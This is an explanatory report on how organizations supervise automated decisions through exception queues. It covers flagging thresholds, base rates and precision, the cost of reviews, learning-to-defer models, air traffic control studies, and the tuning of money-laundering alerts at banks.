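# Management by exception: how organizations supervise automation through queues of flagged cases

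## What an exception queue is and where the idea comes from

Management by exception is a way of supervising work in which the manager is told only about cases that depart from a set standard. The idea comes from late nineteenth-century factory management, and many large organizations now supervise software this way. Banks, insurers, online platforms and benefit agencies let programs handle most payments, claims, posts and applications, and put the rest in an exception queue, a list of cases for staff to decide.

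Suppose somebody orders a £900 camera from an online shop and pays by card. The shop's software scores every card payment from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles past frauds. This one scores 91 because the card comes from one country, the delivery address is in another, and the customer opened the account an hour ago. Most orders go straight to the warehouse, but the shop holds any that score above 85, so this one goes onto a list. Twenty minutes later an employee opens it, rings the number given, gets no answer and cancels the order.

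The incoming cases are all the card orders that reach the shop that night. The flagging rule is the score together with the cut-off of 85, which is called the threshold. Orders below the threshold get an automatic outcome, here shipment, without an employee looking at them. A shop might add a second cut-off, say at 98, above which the software cancels orders by itself, so an automatic outcome can also go against the buyer. The held order is an alert in the exception queue, and the employee is its reviewer. If the buyer was honest and writes in to complain, that is an appeal, and somebody has to look at the order again. The reviewer's verdict and the discovery, weeks later, that some shipped orders were frauds are both feedback, which goes into the records the shop will use to build its next scoring model.

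Appeals correct only wrongly cancelled orders, because an honest customer may well write in about a camera that was never sent, but a thief who receives one will not. Feedback is also incomplete, because the shop seldom learns for certain whether the orders it cancelled were fraudulent.

### From Taylor's assistant to the computer

The idea is usually traced to *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911), first published in 1903. Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", thought it sad, and not at all rare, that the head of a big firm should sit "swamped at his desk" under letters and reports, initialing each one in the belief that this kept him in touch. Under what Taylor called the exception principle, the manager gets only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or standards. An assistant reviews even these first and points out the exceptions, both the especially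 good and the especially bad. The manager then gets a full view in a few minutes and has the rest of the day for policy and for studying the character and fitness of his senior men.

In Taylor's scheme, the assistant reads every report and, being a person, may notice trouble that nobody told him to look for. The manager can also ask him what he left out. A fraud score also covers every order, but it responds only to patterns that its builders wrote in or that it picked up from past frauds. It also omits Taylor's favorable exceptions, since no alert goes out about an unusually trustworthy customer.

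Taylor shares credit for the idea with Henry Towne, who later wrote the introduction to Taylor's book. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) traces it back to Towne in 1886. By the 1960s the method had its own manual, Bittel's *Management by exception* (1964), with a subtitle about "systematizing and simplifying the managerial job". Managers were applying it to quality control, financial ratios and even employee morale. US Army logistics staff learned it as doctrine. They set limits for their materiel and concentrated on the items outside them, as the Army's own *Management by Exception* describes.

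Nobody had settled what counts as an exception. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that very little had been published on the question, and found this curious because nobody can manage by exception without a definition. Lewis defined an exception as a significant change with an identifiable cause. By that definition, the camera order is not yet an exception when it enters the queue, because the software has found something unusual but the reviewer still has to find the cause.

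In the mid-1970s, engineers adopted the idea under the name of supervisory control, for machinery that a person could not sensibly steer by hand from moment to moment. In supervisory control, a computer runs the process by itself for a while and within limits, while a person watches and steps in from time to time. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, for instance, studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. The computer could now fill the role of Taylor's assistant. Earl Wiener, whom Dekker and Woods quote, wrote in 1988 that "lower-level managers or computers flag exceptions", as if the two were interchangeable.

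Some early experiences were bad. Dekker and Woods recount the 1976 Hoogovens report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the automatic process was doing. They did not know how a manual correction would interact with the corrections the system was already making, so they often did nothing, and the problems got worse.

### Several levels of control at once

Supervisory control theorists' best-known way to describe how much a person has handed over to automation is a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan's work in the 1970s. The table below condenses Dekker and Woods's version and adds where each level might occur in the camera shop.

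| Level | What the software does | In the camera shop (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | A clerk checks a telephone order by hand |
| 2–4 | Lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | The reviewer's screen recommends "cancel" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A held order stays held until a reviewer acts |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A held order ships after six hours unless a reviewer cancels it |
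| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Each shipment triggers a notice to staff |
| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked, or only if it "decides" to | Staff can look up any shipped order, but nobody has to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Staff have no means of stopping a shipment |

An exception queue operates at more than one level of this scale. In the same shop at the same time, unflagged orders run at about level 8 and flagged ones at level 5 or 6. Neither "automated" nor "human-reviewed" therefore accurately describes the whole operation.

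An unread case waits at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. This difference is easy to overlook because the reviewer's screen may look identical at both levels. An organization with too few reviewers will build up a backlog at level 5, while at level 6 it will let cases through unreviewed.

Dekker and Woods object that the scale leaves open how the supervisor should decide when to move from one level to another. In an exception queue, the flagging rule determines when to move, case by case, and the reviewer finds out afterwards.

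### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate mostly uses a cruder vocabulary than Sheridan's. "The loop" is a decision process, and a human in the loop is someone who must give a command before the system acts. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the expression in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, so it is at least sixty years old. A human on the loop can intervene in an automated process but does not need to approve each action. Human Rights Watch drew the same distinction for weapons in 2012 and added "out of the loop" for robots that select targets and deliver force with no human input.

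It is unclear who coined "on the loop". The phrase was in military use by May 2009, when the US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) listed a capability for "supervisory control ('man on the loop')" among its assumptions, and it may well be older. The Air Force was using it as a new name for the 1970s idea of supervisory control. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reported that people would increasingly monitor the aircraft and keep the authority to override them.

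In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then commanded North American air defense, told a Senate committee that the military should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Machines would do what they can and identify the key areas where people must decide. The exception principle describes the same arrangement for a factory manager. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) accuses policymakers of using the phrase to move people further away from the systems they answer for.

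DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, has a different objection that is more useful for exception queues. Whether a person is in or on the loop depends on how one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. In the shop, the reviewer is in the loop if the process is handling one held order. If the process is handling one shipped order, at most one person is on the loop, and perhaps nobody is. If the process is handling the month's orders as a whole, the manager who can change the threshold is on the loop and may never see an order. So a company can truthfully say that it keeps a human in the loop while its staff look at one order in a hundred.

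The queue also divides responsibility between the reviewers, who answer for the flagged cases, and the manager, who answers for the ninety-nine orders in a hundred that ship automatically. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) warned that automation was creating jobs with very high levels of responsibility and very little to do. That description fits the manager's job but not that of reviewers in a busy queue, who have plenty to do.

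### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods, who were studying how air traffic controllers might supervise aircraft that choose their own routes, found that the theory of management by exception had confused anomalies with exceptions. They define an anomaly as behavior of the underlying process that departs from a standard or from what people expected, and an exception as a judgment about how well somebody else is handling the situation or will handle it. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but if the crews have seen each other and are turning away, there may be no exception and no reason for the controller to step in.

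Two more invented cases from the shop show the difference. A regular customer orders from a hotel abroad, the software texts her to confirm, and she does. The order is an anomaly, but the system has dealt with it, so a reviewer who opens it is wasting his time. In the second case, a thief has taken over another customer's account and phone number. He orders something she might well have bought, to an address she has used before, and answers the confirmation text himself. The order looks normal, but the check has failed and a person should know about it.

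Flagging rules mostly detect anomalies because software can measure them. Dekker and Woods say that developers have tried to avoid the harder judgment of when a supervisor is needed by defining those situations in advance, usually as a value crossing a threshold. They also cite research in which effective supervisors actively check how well the people or machines under them are handling the work, rather than waiting for reports. A reviewer who only handles items from a queue has little chance to do this.

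This report uses the established name "exception queue", although most items in such a queue are anomalies in Dekker and Woods's sense. The reviewer has to find out whether any of them are exceptions.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

Any case that passes through a flagging rule ends up in one of four groups. If the rule flags a truly bad case, that is a hit, and if it flags a harmless one, that is a false alarm. A bad case that it lets through is a miss. A harmless case that it lets through is a correct pass. Suppose the shop takes 100,000 card orders in a month and 100 of them are fraudulent (invented figures, like the rest):

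| | Fraudulent | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 hits | 920 false alarms | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 misses | 98,980 correct passes | 99,000 |
| All | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly bad, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1 percent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly bad, here 80 in 1,000, or 8 percent. Recall is the share of truly bad cases that the rule flags, here 80 in 100, or 80 percent.

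The other 92 percent of alerts are harmless. Banks often call this false-alarm share the "false-positive rate", which can be confusing because statisticians use that term for the share of harmless cases that get flagged. In this example, that is 920 of 99,900 harmless cases, or about 0.9 percent.

The shop can estimate its precision from the reviewers' work. To measure recall, someone has to find the fraudulent orders that were missed, which are not in the queue. A hit means only that a fraudulent order reached a reviewer, who may still let it through.

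### The case for the arrangement

These figures make a good case for the queue, even with a precision of only 8 percent. The shop's staff can check only 1,000 orders a month. If they picked orders at random, they would expect to find one fraud, but by checking the flagged orders they find eighty. This eightyfold gain is the precision divided by the base rate, 8 percent over 0.1 percent, and it measures how many times more fraud the staff find per hour of checking because of the rule.

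Management theorists have made the same point about attention without reference to fraud. *A Positive Theory of Accounting-Based Management by Exception* (2022) treats thresholds as a way for an organization to analyze cases in advance, while it has time to plan, and then send the manager only a short message. The manager can keep control without working through the details again. The economist Moritz Mosenhauer's model goes further, implying that if a manager overreacts to unusual events, a firm may do better to withhold some valuable information, even if sending and reading it took no time, effort or money. This claim is stranger than Taylor's and holds only under the model's assumptions, but it offers a possible reason besides saving time for keeping cases from a manager.

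People also have a limited ability to watch for rare events. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching for rare faults. Reading through orders is a somewhat different task from watching a dial, but when only one order in a thousand is fraudulent, the two must be similar.

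Bainbridge then asked who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. In the shop, nobody notices for some weeks. The twenty fraudulent orders that the rule missed have already shipped, and the shop will first hear about them from the cardholders' banks.

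## How a threshold decides what people see

The camera shop could catch some of its twenty missed frauds by lowering the threshold. It would then have more than 1,000 orders a month to check, and most of the extra ones would be harmless. Whether that is worthwhile depends first on the base rate, the recall and the false-positive rate.

### From base rate to precision

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. Of all the cases that arrive, the rule correctly flags a share b × r and wrongly flags a share (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

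precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, the theorem for working back from a piece of evidence (an alert) to the probability of one possible cause (fraud).

Suppose a card issuer screens 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and is choosing between two thresholds (all figures invented):

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 75% |
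| False-positive rate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Hits | 900 | 750 |
| Misses | 100 | 250 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 4,995 |
| Alerts | 20,880 | 5,745 |
| Precision | 4.3% | 13.1% |

If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about one in 23 alerts is a fraud under a rule that catches 90 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest payments. Out of a million payments, the rule flags 900 of the 1,000 frauds and 19,980 of the 999,000 honest payments. Somebody who hears only the 90 and 2 percent figures will probably expect most alerts to be frauds.

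The odds of fraud among the alerts equal the odds among all payments multiplied by r/f, the recall divided by the false-positive rate. At the lower threshold r/f is 45, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 1 to 22. At the higher threshold it is 150, and the odds are about 1 to 7. For half the alerts to be frauds, r/f would have to be about 1,000, for instance a recall of 75 percent with a false-positive rate of 0.075 percent. To reach that without losing most of its recall, an issuer probably needs a better rule, not just a different threshold.

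Raising the threshold removes 15,135 alerts, of which only 150, or about one in 101, are frauds. The share of frauds is therefore much lower among alerts just above the lower threshold than in the queue as a whole, and a manager who judges them by the table's average of one in 23 will overestimate what the extra reviewing achieves.

### How rare card fraud is

A base rate of 0.1 percent is realistic for online payments but much too high for card payments in general. Cards issued in the European Economic Area were used for about 111.05 billion payments in 2024, of which 17.06 million (about 0.015 percent) were fraudulent, according to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank. French cardholders made 4.74 billion internet payments in 2025, of which 5.5 million (about 0.12 percent) were fraudulent, according to the *Rapport annuel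 2025* (2026) by OSMP, France's payment-security observatory.

The last two columns below show what precision the invented rule would have at these real base rates if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same.

| Card payments | Fraudulent, by number | Precision, lower threshold | Precision, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, EEA, 2024 (EBA) | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| All, EEA, 2024 (EBA) | 0.015% | 0.7% | 2.3% |
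| All, France, 2025 (OSMP) | 0.029% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Remote, EEA, 2024 (EBA) | 0.068% | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| Internet, France, 2025 (OSMP) | 0.116% | 5.0% | 14.9% |

The same software with the same settings would produce a tolerable queue of flagged cases for a web shop and a nearly useless one for a supermarket till.

These base rates are probably too low for this purpose, because they count only successful frauds, while a flagging rule also has to deal with those that are stopped. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, lists £594.9 million in fraud losses on UK cards in 2025 and £1,333.3 million in prevented card fraud, so attempted fraud was about three times as large as successful fraud by value. If the ratio were similar by number of frauds across the EEA, the 0.7 percent in the table would become about 2 percent.

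### What a review is worth

Precision alone does not settle where the threshold should be, since a queue with 4 percent precision may be worth reading if each fraud is expensive. Let p be the probability that a particular case is bad, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of a review, including the nuisance to an honest customer who has to wait. If reviewers always reach the right verdict, a review avoids an expected loss of p × L. It is worth doing when p × L > c, or in other words when

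p > c / L

Suppose a review costs the camera shop £3 (an invented figure, like the other costs below). A £900 camera is worth checking if the chance of fraud is above one in 300, and a £20 phone case if it is above 15 percent. A shop that holds every order with a score above 85, whatever its price, will check too many phone cases and too few cameras.

To estimate p, the shop first has to work out from its records what share of past orders with similar scores were fraudulent. It can't use the score itself as p, because the suspicious camera order scored 91 out of 100, yet only 8 percent of the shop's flagged orders were fraudulent.

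The card issuer must decide whether to read the 15,135 alerts that lie between its two thresholds. Reading them would cost £45,405, at £3 each, and uncover 150 frauds, so the lower threshold saves money only if the average fraud costs more than £303. UK Finance puts the average loss from remote purchase fraud at £132 per card in 2025, down from £300 in 2016. On that figure, the issuer should choose the higher threshold and let 150 more frauds through, although the frauds that banks stop may well be larger than the ones that succeed.

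The threshold also depends on who bears the loss L. According to the EBA, customers bore 38 percent of card-fraud losses in 2024 and around 85 percent of losses from fraudulent credit transfers. If a bank bears only 15 percent of a loss and counts nothing else, the probability of fraud at which a review pays for itself is nearly seven times what it would be if the bank bore the whole loss.

The same comparison works for software that answers questions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a language model whose answers an expert can check. The best policy is to hand the question to the expert when E × (1 − h) exceeds the marginal cost of review, where h is the probability that the answer is right and E is the cost of a wrong one. The cost of review includes the delay that one more case causes for later ones. If a wrong answer costs twenty times as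 much as a review, the expert should see every answer that is less than 95 percent likely to be right. This assumes that the expert never errs.

### Approve, review or refuse

The shop can use the same method to set a second threshold, above which the software cancels orders by itself. Let G be the cost of refusing an honest customer, in lost profit and goodwill. Approving an order has an expected cost of p × L, refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × G, and a review by someone who is always right costs c. The cheapest arrangement is to approve automatically when p is below c / L, refuse automatically when p is above 1 − c / G, and send everything in between to a person.

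If a review costs £3 and losing an honest customer costs £60, the £900 camera order should go to a reviewer whenever the chance of fraud is between 0.33 and 95 percent. This range narrows as reviews get more expensive. Above £56.25 per review, sending the order to a reviewer is never worthwhile, because the cheaper of the two automatic outcomes never has an expected cost higher than that.

Reviewers' mistakes also narrow the range of fraud probabilities at which a review is worthwhile, mostly by lowering the upper limit. Suppose reviewers let through a fifth of the frauds they see and cancel 5 percent of the honest orders. A review now costs £3 plus the expected cost of those mistakes, and the range shrinks to between about 0.8 and 23 percent. For an order with a 50 percent chance of fraud, refusal has an expected cost of £30, while review has an expected cost of £94.50, nearly all of it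 from the chance that the reviewer approves a fraud.

By this arithmetic the shop should refuse such orders automatically, although half the buyers are honest. The formula includes the £60 the shop loses when it refuses an honest buyer and leaves out the buyer's own loss. That omission hardly matters for cameras, but a benefit agency that set its upper threshold the same way would ignore whether a wrongly refused claimant could still pay the rent.

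*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes how online platforms use two thresholds to moderate content. Software estimates how harmful each post is, removes it if the estimate is above the upper threshold, leaves it up if the estimate is below the lower one, and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. The paper cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer per month. At that ratio, the gap between the thresholds must depend far more on the number of reviewers than on any calculation of what a review is worth.

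### Why borderline cases are not always the best use of a reviewer

Lykouris and Weng show that sending people the cases the software is least sure about is the right policy only under certain conditions. In their model, each type of post has an average harm, which the software can learn. Individual posts vary around that average, and only a human reviewer sees the harm of a particular post. Harm is negative when the platform is better off keeping the post. If harm follows a normal distribution (the usual bell curve) with the same spread for every type, reviewers do the most good on types whose average harm is close to zero, but this may not be true if the spreads differ.

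Suppose there are two types of post. Half the posts of the first type are mildly rude, with a harm of +1, and half are mildly useful, with a harm of −1. The average is zero, right on the borderline, but the software loses only 0.5 per post on average by treating them all alike. Posts of the second type contain a phrase that friends use as a joke. Nine in ten are harmless banter, with a harm of −10, and one in ten is a real threat, with a harm of +40. The average is −5, well below the borderline, so the software keeps them all and loses 4 per post on average from the threats it leaves up. Reviewing a post of the second type is therefore worth eight times as much as reviewing one of the first.

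Lykouris and Weng therefore rank types of post by the expected loss from the better of the two automatic decisions, multiplied by how long people will keep seeing the post. For payments, this means considering the amount as well as the probability of fraud. A £5,000 payment with a 2 percent chance of fraud has an expected loss of £100 if approved, compared with £2.50 for a £5 payment with a 50 percent chance.

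The model also assumes that reviewers see the true harm of a post, which is generous. A reviewer helps when he has or can find information that the software lacks. The shop's employee, for example, can ring the customer. If he could see only the country codes and account age that the software had already used, he would probably do little better than the software on a borderline order, and might do worse.

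### Models that learn when to hand over

A threshold on the software's confidence takes no account of how good the reviewer is at a particular kind of case. In learning to defer, developers use past cases to train a system to choose between deciding a case itself and handing it to a person. For each case, let d be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it decides. The cost of the case is

(1 − d) × (cost of the model's error) + d × (cost of the reviewer's error + cost of the review)

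where an error costs nothing if the verdict is right. Training searches for the handover rule with the lowest average cost over many past cases. Saketos and colleagues name Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as the founding work, which trained the deciding model together with the handover rule. A model trained this way can afford to be bad at the cases that people do well. Other researchers train only the handover rule and leave an existing model as it is.

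Suppose the software is right on 70 percent of orders from new customers abroad and 60 percent of orders with a changed delivery address (these figures are also invented). A confidence threshold would send the changed addresses to a reviewer first. But if reviewers are right on 95 percent of the foreign orders and only 62 percent of the changed addresses, review raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on the foreign orders and 2 on the changed addresses, so the foreign orders should go first. To measure this difference, the developers need cases with both the reviewer's verdict and the correct answer, and most companies have few of those outside the queue.

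Some recent tests use human judgments, though not from people working through a queue. Two of them rely on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that about 2,700 paid online workers labeled. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sorted these labels into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each expert was reliable on only some kinds of picture. Its method sent pictures to the better-suited expert, and the experts' answers were markedly more accurate than under a simple rule. Under that rule, the software labeled every picture on which it was at least 50 percent confident, and the rest went to an expert chosen at random. The result is encouraging, but the experimenters had created the differences between experts that the method used, so a bank's gain would depend on whether its own reviewers differ as much.

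In the other test, reported in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), one method reached about 95 percent accuracy, but all of that accuracy came from the human labelers. A buyer who looked only at the combined figure might miss this and pay for an automated system that leaves the work to the staff.

### Too early or too late

All these rules treat a case as complete when it arrives. For example, waiting does not change whether a payment is fraudulent. Dekker and Woods studied the opposite situation, in which the trouble develops while the supervisor is deciding whether to step in.

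The researchers brought together four working air traffic controllers, a flight dispatcher and an airline pilot, and gave them the rules proposed for aircraft that choose their own routes. In the incident the paper describes most fully, two streams of traffic cross and one aircraft signals that its radio has failed. Nobody knows where it will land, and its altitude reporting also failed just after it reported starting a climb, so nobody knows how high it is.

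One controller wanted to take all the incoming aircraft under direct control at once, five miles apart. Another said this would be a "mad scramble". The group considered having every pilot announce each maneuver in advance, but one controller said he would not care to hear it when he was busy. Taking over only the leading aircraft would leave controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which might be worse than doing nothing. A general warning was not much use unless the controllers knew what the silent aircraft would do. Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, since they didn't have all the parameters.

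The participants disagreed about when to intervene, how many aircraft to take over and how much freedom to take away from each. Dekker and Woods attribute this to how the three decisions depend on each other. A controller who acts early does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so he has to restrict many of them with little evidence to justify it. If he waits until he knows, he has time to deal with only a few and has to give them detailed orders.

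In their view, an automatic alarm does not remove the dilemma, because whoever sets its threshold has to make the same choice in advance. If the threshold is high, the controller takes over when the situation is already getting worse. If it is low, he gets an alert before there is anything meaningful to see, from a machine that lacks the context he has. Either way, control passes from fully automatic to fully manual in one step. They would prefer a machine that continuously reports how difficult it is to keep things steady, so that the controller can investigate before having to take over.

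The evidence for this is thin. Six people discussed still pictures of a radar screen, with no hard time limit, in a study that its authors call exploratory. They say that other incidents in the same series, such as thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, confirmed that the three choices depend on each other. The session shows that experienced people can find such a problem very hard even with time to talk, but it did not test what one controller would do with real traffic and a minute to decide, or whether practice would help. Dekker and Woods argue that training could not remove the dilemma, but they did not test this. They took the claim that alarms come too early or too late from other work by Woods and Nadine Sarter.

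Most of the argument does not apply to a queue of separate cases, because the evidence against the camera order does not get stronger while it is on hold, and no other order depends on it. A threshold that is too high causes a miss rather than a late alarm, since the reviewer never sees the fraud, and one that is too low causes a false alarm. The dilemma about timing becomes the trade-off between misses and false alarms in the first table, and the shop can put a price on that. If a held order ships automatically after six hours, the deadline limits the reviewer's time but does not make the fraud harder to recognize.

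The argument applies much better when the real case is a series of payments but the software flags them one at a time. UK Finance notes that investment scams often start with small payments that do not look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. If a bank flags the first £50, it has almost nothing to show the customer, who believes in the investment and will probably say that all is well. By the time a £20,000 payment is flagged, much of the victim's savings may already be gone. A reviewer would need something like what Dekker and Woods proposed for controllers, a running view of how the payments to one recipient are growing and the option to ask questions before any single payment crosses a threshold.

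## False alarms and threshold tuning in money-laundering monitoring

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal income as honest income. Rules for detecting it often evaluate several transactions together instead of one payment at a time, which helps catch schemes that build up slowly. But while the owner of a stolen card will complain, usually nobody complains about laundered money, so a bank may never learn whether the customers it suspected were criminals or whether the ones it cleared were honest.

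### One alert, from the rule to the police

Almost all American banks get their monitoring rules from a handful of software vendors, according to *Combating Money Laundering and Other Forms of Illicit Finance* (Baer, 2018), testimony to a Senate committee by the president of an association owned by 25 large banks. One rule in the testimony flags any customer who makes three cash deposits of between $5,000 and $10,000 within three weeks. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000 to the government, so people who want to avoid a report split their cash into smaller deposits, which is known as structuring.

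Suppose a café owner deposits $8,200, $7,500 and $9,100 in cash on three Mondays in July. The bank's software raises an alert, using settings that managers chose long before. The money has usually reached the account by then, so the alert doesn't stop anything, unlike the hold on the camera order. A first-level analyst opens the alert and looks for an ordinary explanation. If the café took in as much last July, the analyst closes the alert and writes down why. If its cash has doubled while its card sales have stayed flat, the analyst passes the alert on as a case.

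A more experienced investigator then looks at the customer as a whole, including her other accounts, the people she pays and any earlier alerts. The investigator can also ask her about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), five US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that bank staff may ask such questions. The investigator makes a recommendation, and the bank's compliance department decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank needs only a suspicion of crime to file.

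Finally, the police decide whether to use the report. In the early years, somebody in law enforcement read every SAR, but by 2017 financial institutions were filing almost two million a year. Baer says investigators generally read one only if the bank has drawn attention to it or a word search connects it to an existing case. The report on the café owner might lie unread until a detective searches for her supplier's name. The law forbids the bank from telling her about the report, so she cannot appeal against it. The bank may never learn whether the report was useful.

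### How many alerts are false

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95 percent of money-laundering alerts are false. Companies that sell software to reduce false alarms account for much of the repetition, which is a reason to look for actual counts.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed its members in 2018 for *Getting to Effectiveness*. Nineteen members, each with at least about $50 billion in assets, supplied figures. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one SAR for every 25 alerts. That 4 percent rate does not establish that the other 96 percent of alerts were false.

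Dividing SARs by alerts does not measure precision, the share of alerts that prove suspicious. Suppose a bank reviews 1,000 alerts and its investigators find 100 of them suspicious. Many of the 100 concern the same customers, so they lead to only 40 SARs. The bank files another ten SARs after a teller's tip or a police inquiry, without any alert. Dividing the 50 SARs by the 1,000 alerts gives a false-alarm share of 95 percent, while counting the 100 alerts that ended in a SAR gives 90 percent. One year's work at one bank can therefore produce the whole commonly quoted range, depending on the counting method.

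Neither figure measures how many of the customers were laundering money. If half of the 100 suspicious alerts concerned honest people, the bank's precision would be only 5 percent. Precision would be higher than that if analysts had also closed some alerts on real launderers.

The survey does support a weaker claim, that the great majority of alerts at these banks probably ended without a report. Even if every SAR had started with an alert, one alert in five would have led to a report only if each SAR had drawn on an average of five alerts. A figure of 90 percent or more is plausible for large American banks in 2017, but it is a guess for a small bank, another country or the software of 2026.

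### What becomes of the reports

Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. (The ratio of SARs to alerts was also 4 percent, but this is a coincidence.) Baer mentions one bank where the figure was about 7 percent. SARs about structuring were particularly unlikely to lead to an inquiry. Structuring accounted for 18 percent of alerts at the banks that sorted them by type, but only 3,545 of the resulting SARs drew an inquiry.

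Follow-up inquiries probably understate how useful SARs are, because a detective who finds what she needs in the report has no reason to contact the bank. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the US Congress's auditors, instead surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies. More than 72 percent had used reports from FinCEN's database between 2015 and 2018, though the database holds cash reports as well as SARs. In 2018, agencies with direct access searched it in connection with about 133,000 cases, 31 percent more than in 2014.

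Banks tend to cite the 4 percent figure, and police tend to cite the 72 percent figure. Both can be true, since most investigators may use the database while most of the reports in it go unread.

Newer official figures don't count alerts either. Between 2021 and 2025 American authorities won 6,441 convictions of individuals under the main federal laundering laws, according to the Financial Action Task Force, the international standard-setter, whose evaluation is described in ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026). If institutions had kept filing SARs at their 2017 rate, there would have been about 1,450 for each conviction. This ratio is an even worse measure of false alarms than the others, because many SARs concern frauds that prosecutors charge as fraud rather than laundering, and a single conviction may draw on dozens of SARs.

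Some reports are useful only when analyzed together. Morrison Foerster notes that in September 2026 FinCEN identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity linked to digital-asset investment scams by analyzing 33,904 reports. A bank that filed one of them may never have received an inquiry about it.

### Tuning a threshold

Banks call adjusting their thresholds "tuning." A hypothetical bank flags every customer who deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a month. Its analysts first divide customers into segments with similar habits, in this case households and cash businesses such as cafés. Then they sort last year's alerts by amount and count how many led to a suspicious activity report (SAR).

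| Cash paid in over a month | Businesses: alerts | Ended in a SAR | Households: alerts | Ended in a SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000–20,000 | 6,000 | 30 (0.5%) | 800 | 64 (8%) |
| $20,000–30,000 | 2,500 | 50 (2%) | 150 | 15 (10%) |
| Over $30,000 | 1,500 | 120 (8%) | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| All | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 1,000 | 85 (8.5%) |

If the bank did not separate households from businesses, it would see that only 94 of the 6,800 alerts in the lowest band ended in a SAR, and it might raise the threshold to $20,000 for everybody. For households, this would remove only 800 alerts, 64 of which led to a SAR. Raising the threshold for businesses alone would remove 6,000 alerts, 30 of which led to a SAR. The household threshold may be too high, since 8 percent of the alerts just above it end in a SAR and the rate is unlikely to fall to zero just below $10,000. To find out, the analysts would have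 to review a sample of households below the threshold.

Finer segments are not always better. Only six household alerts above $30,000 ended in a SAR, so two more or fewer would change the percentage a good deal. Criminals also have some choice of segment, since someone who opens a café to launder money gets the threshold for cafés.

The counts depend on the people who closed the alerts. If analysts have learned that a café with $15,000 in cash is nearly always honest, they may close such alerts quickly, and the 0.5 percent will partly reflect their haste. The table also gives every SAR the same weight. The 30 that the bank would lose might all concern careless shopkeepers, or one might concern a front for a drug cartel.

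For businesses, a new threshold of $20,000 would remove 60 percent of the alerts and 15 percent of those that ended in a SAR. A threshold of $30,000 would remove 85 percent and 40 percent. The right threshold can't be determined from the table alone, so before choosing one, the bank needs to decide what share of the alerts that end in a SAR it is willing to lose. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever loss its staffing requires.

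Bank of America seems to have given in to this temptation. The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) summarizes the orders in which FinCEN and two other agencies penalized the bank that October. For most of the period covered, the bank had no objective limit on how much suspicious activity it was prepared to miss. Its validation reports contained repeated warnings that the risk weights were wrong and that cases below the threshold were yielding SARs. Yet in 2021 the bank recalibrated the weights, lowering them on balance, and presented the change as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of SARs. When it finally lowered its thresholds, it expected investigations to double and projected that it would need roughly 750 more staff.

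A bank can reasonably consider how many alerts its staff can handle, since unread alerts don't help it catch anyone. But it should also estimate what it will miss and act on that estimate. The record of a threshold change should therefore contain the old and new values, the data, the expected loss of SARs and the name of whoever accepted that loss. A reader can then see whether managers based the change on risk or on staffing.

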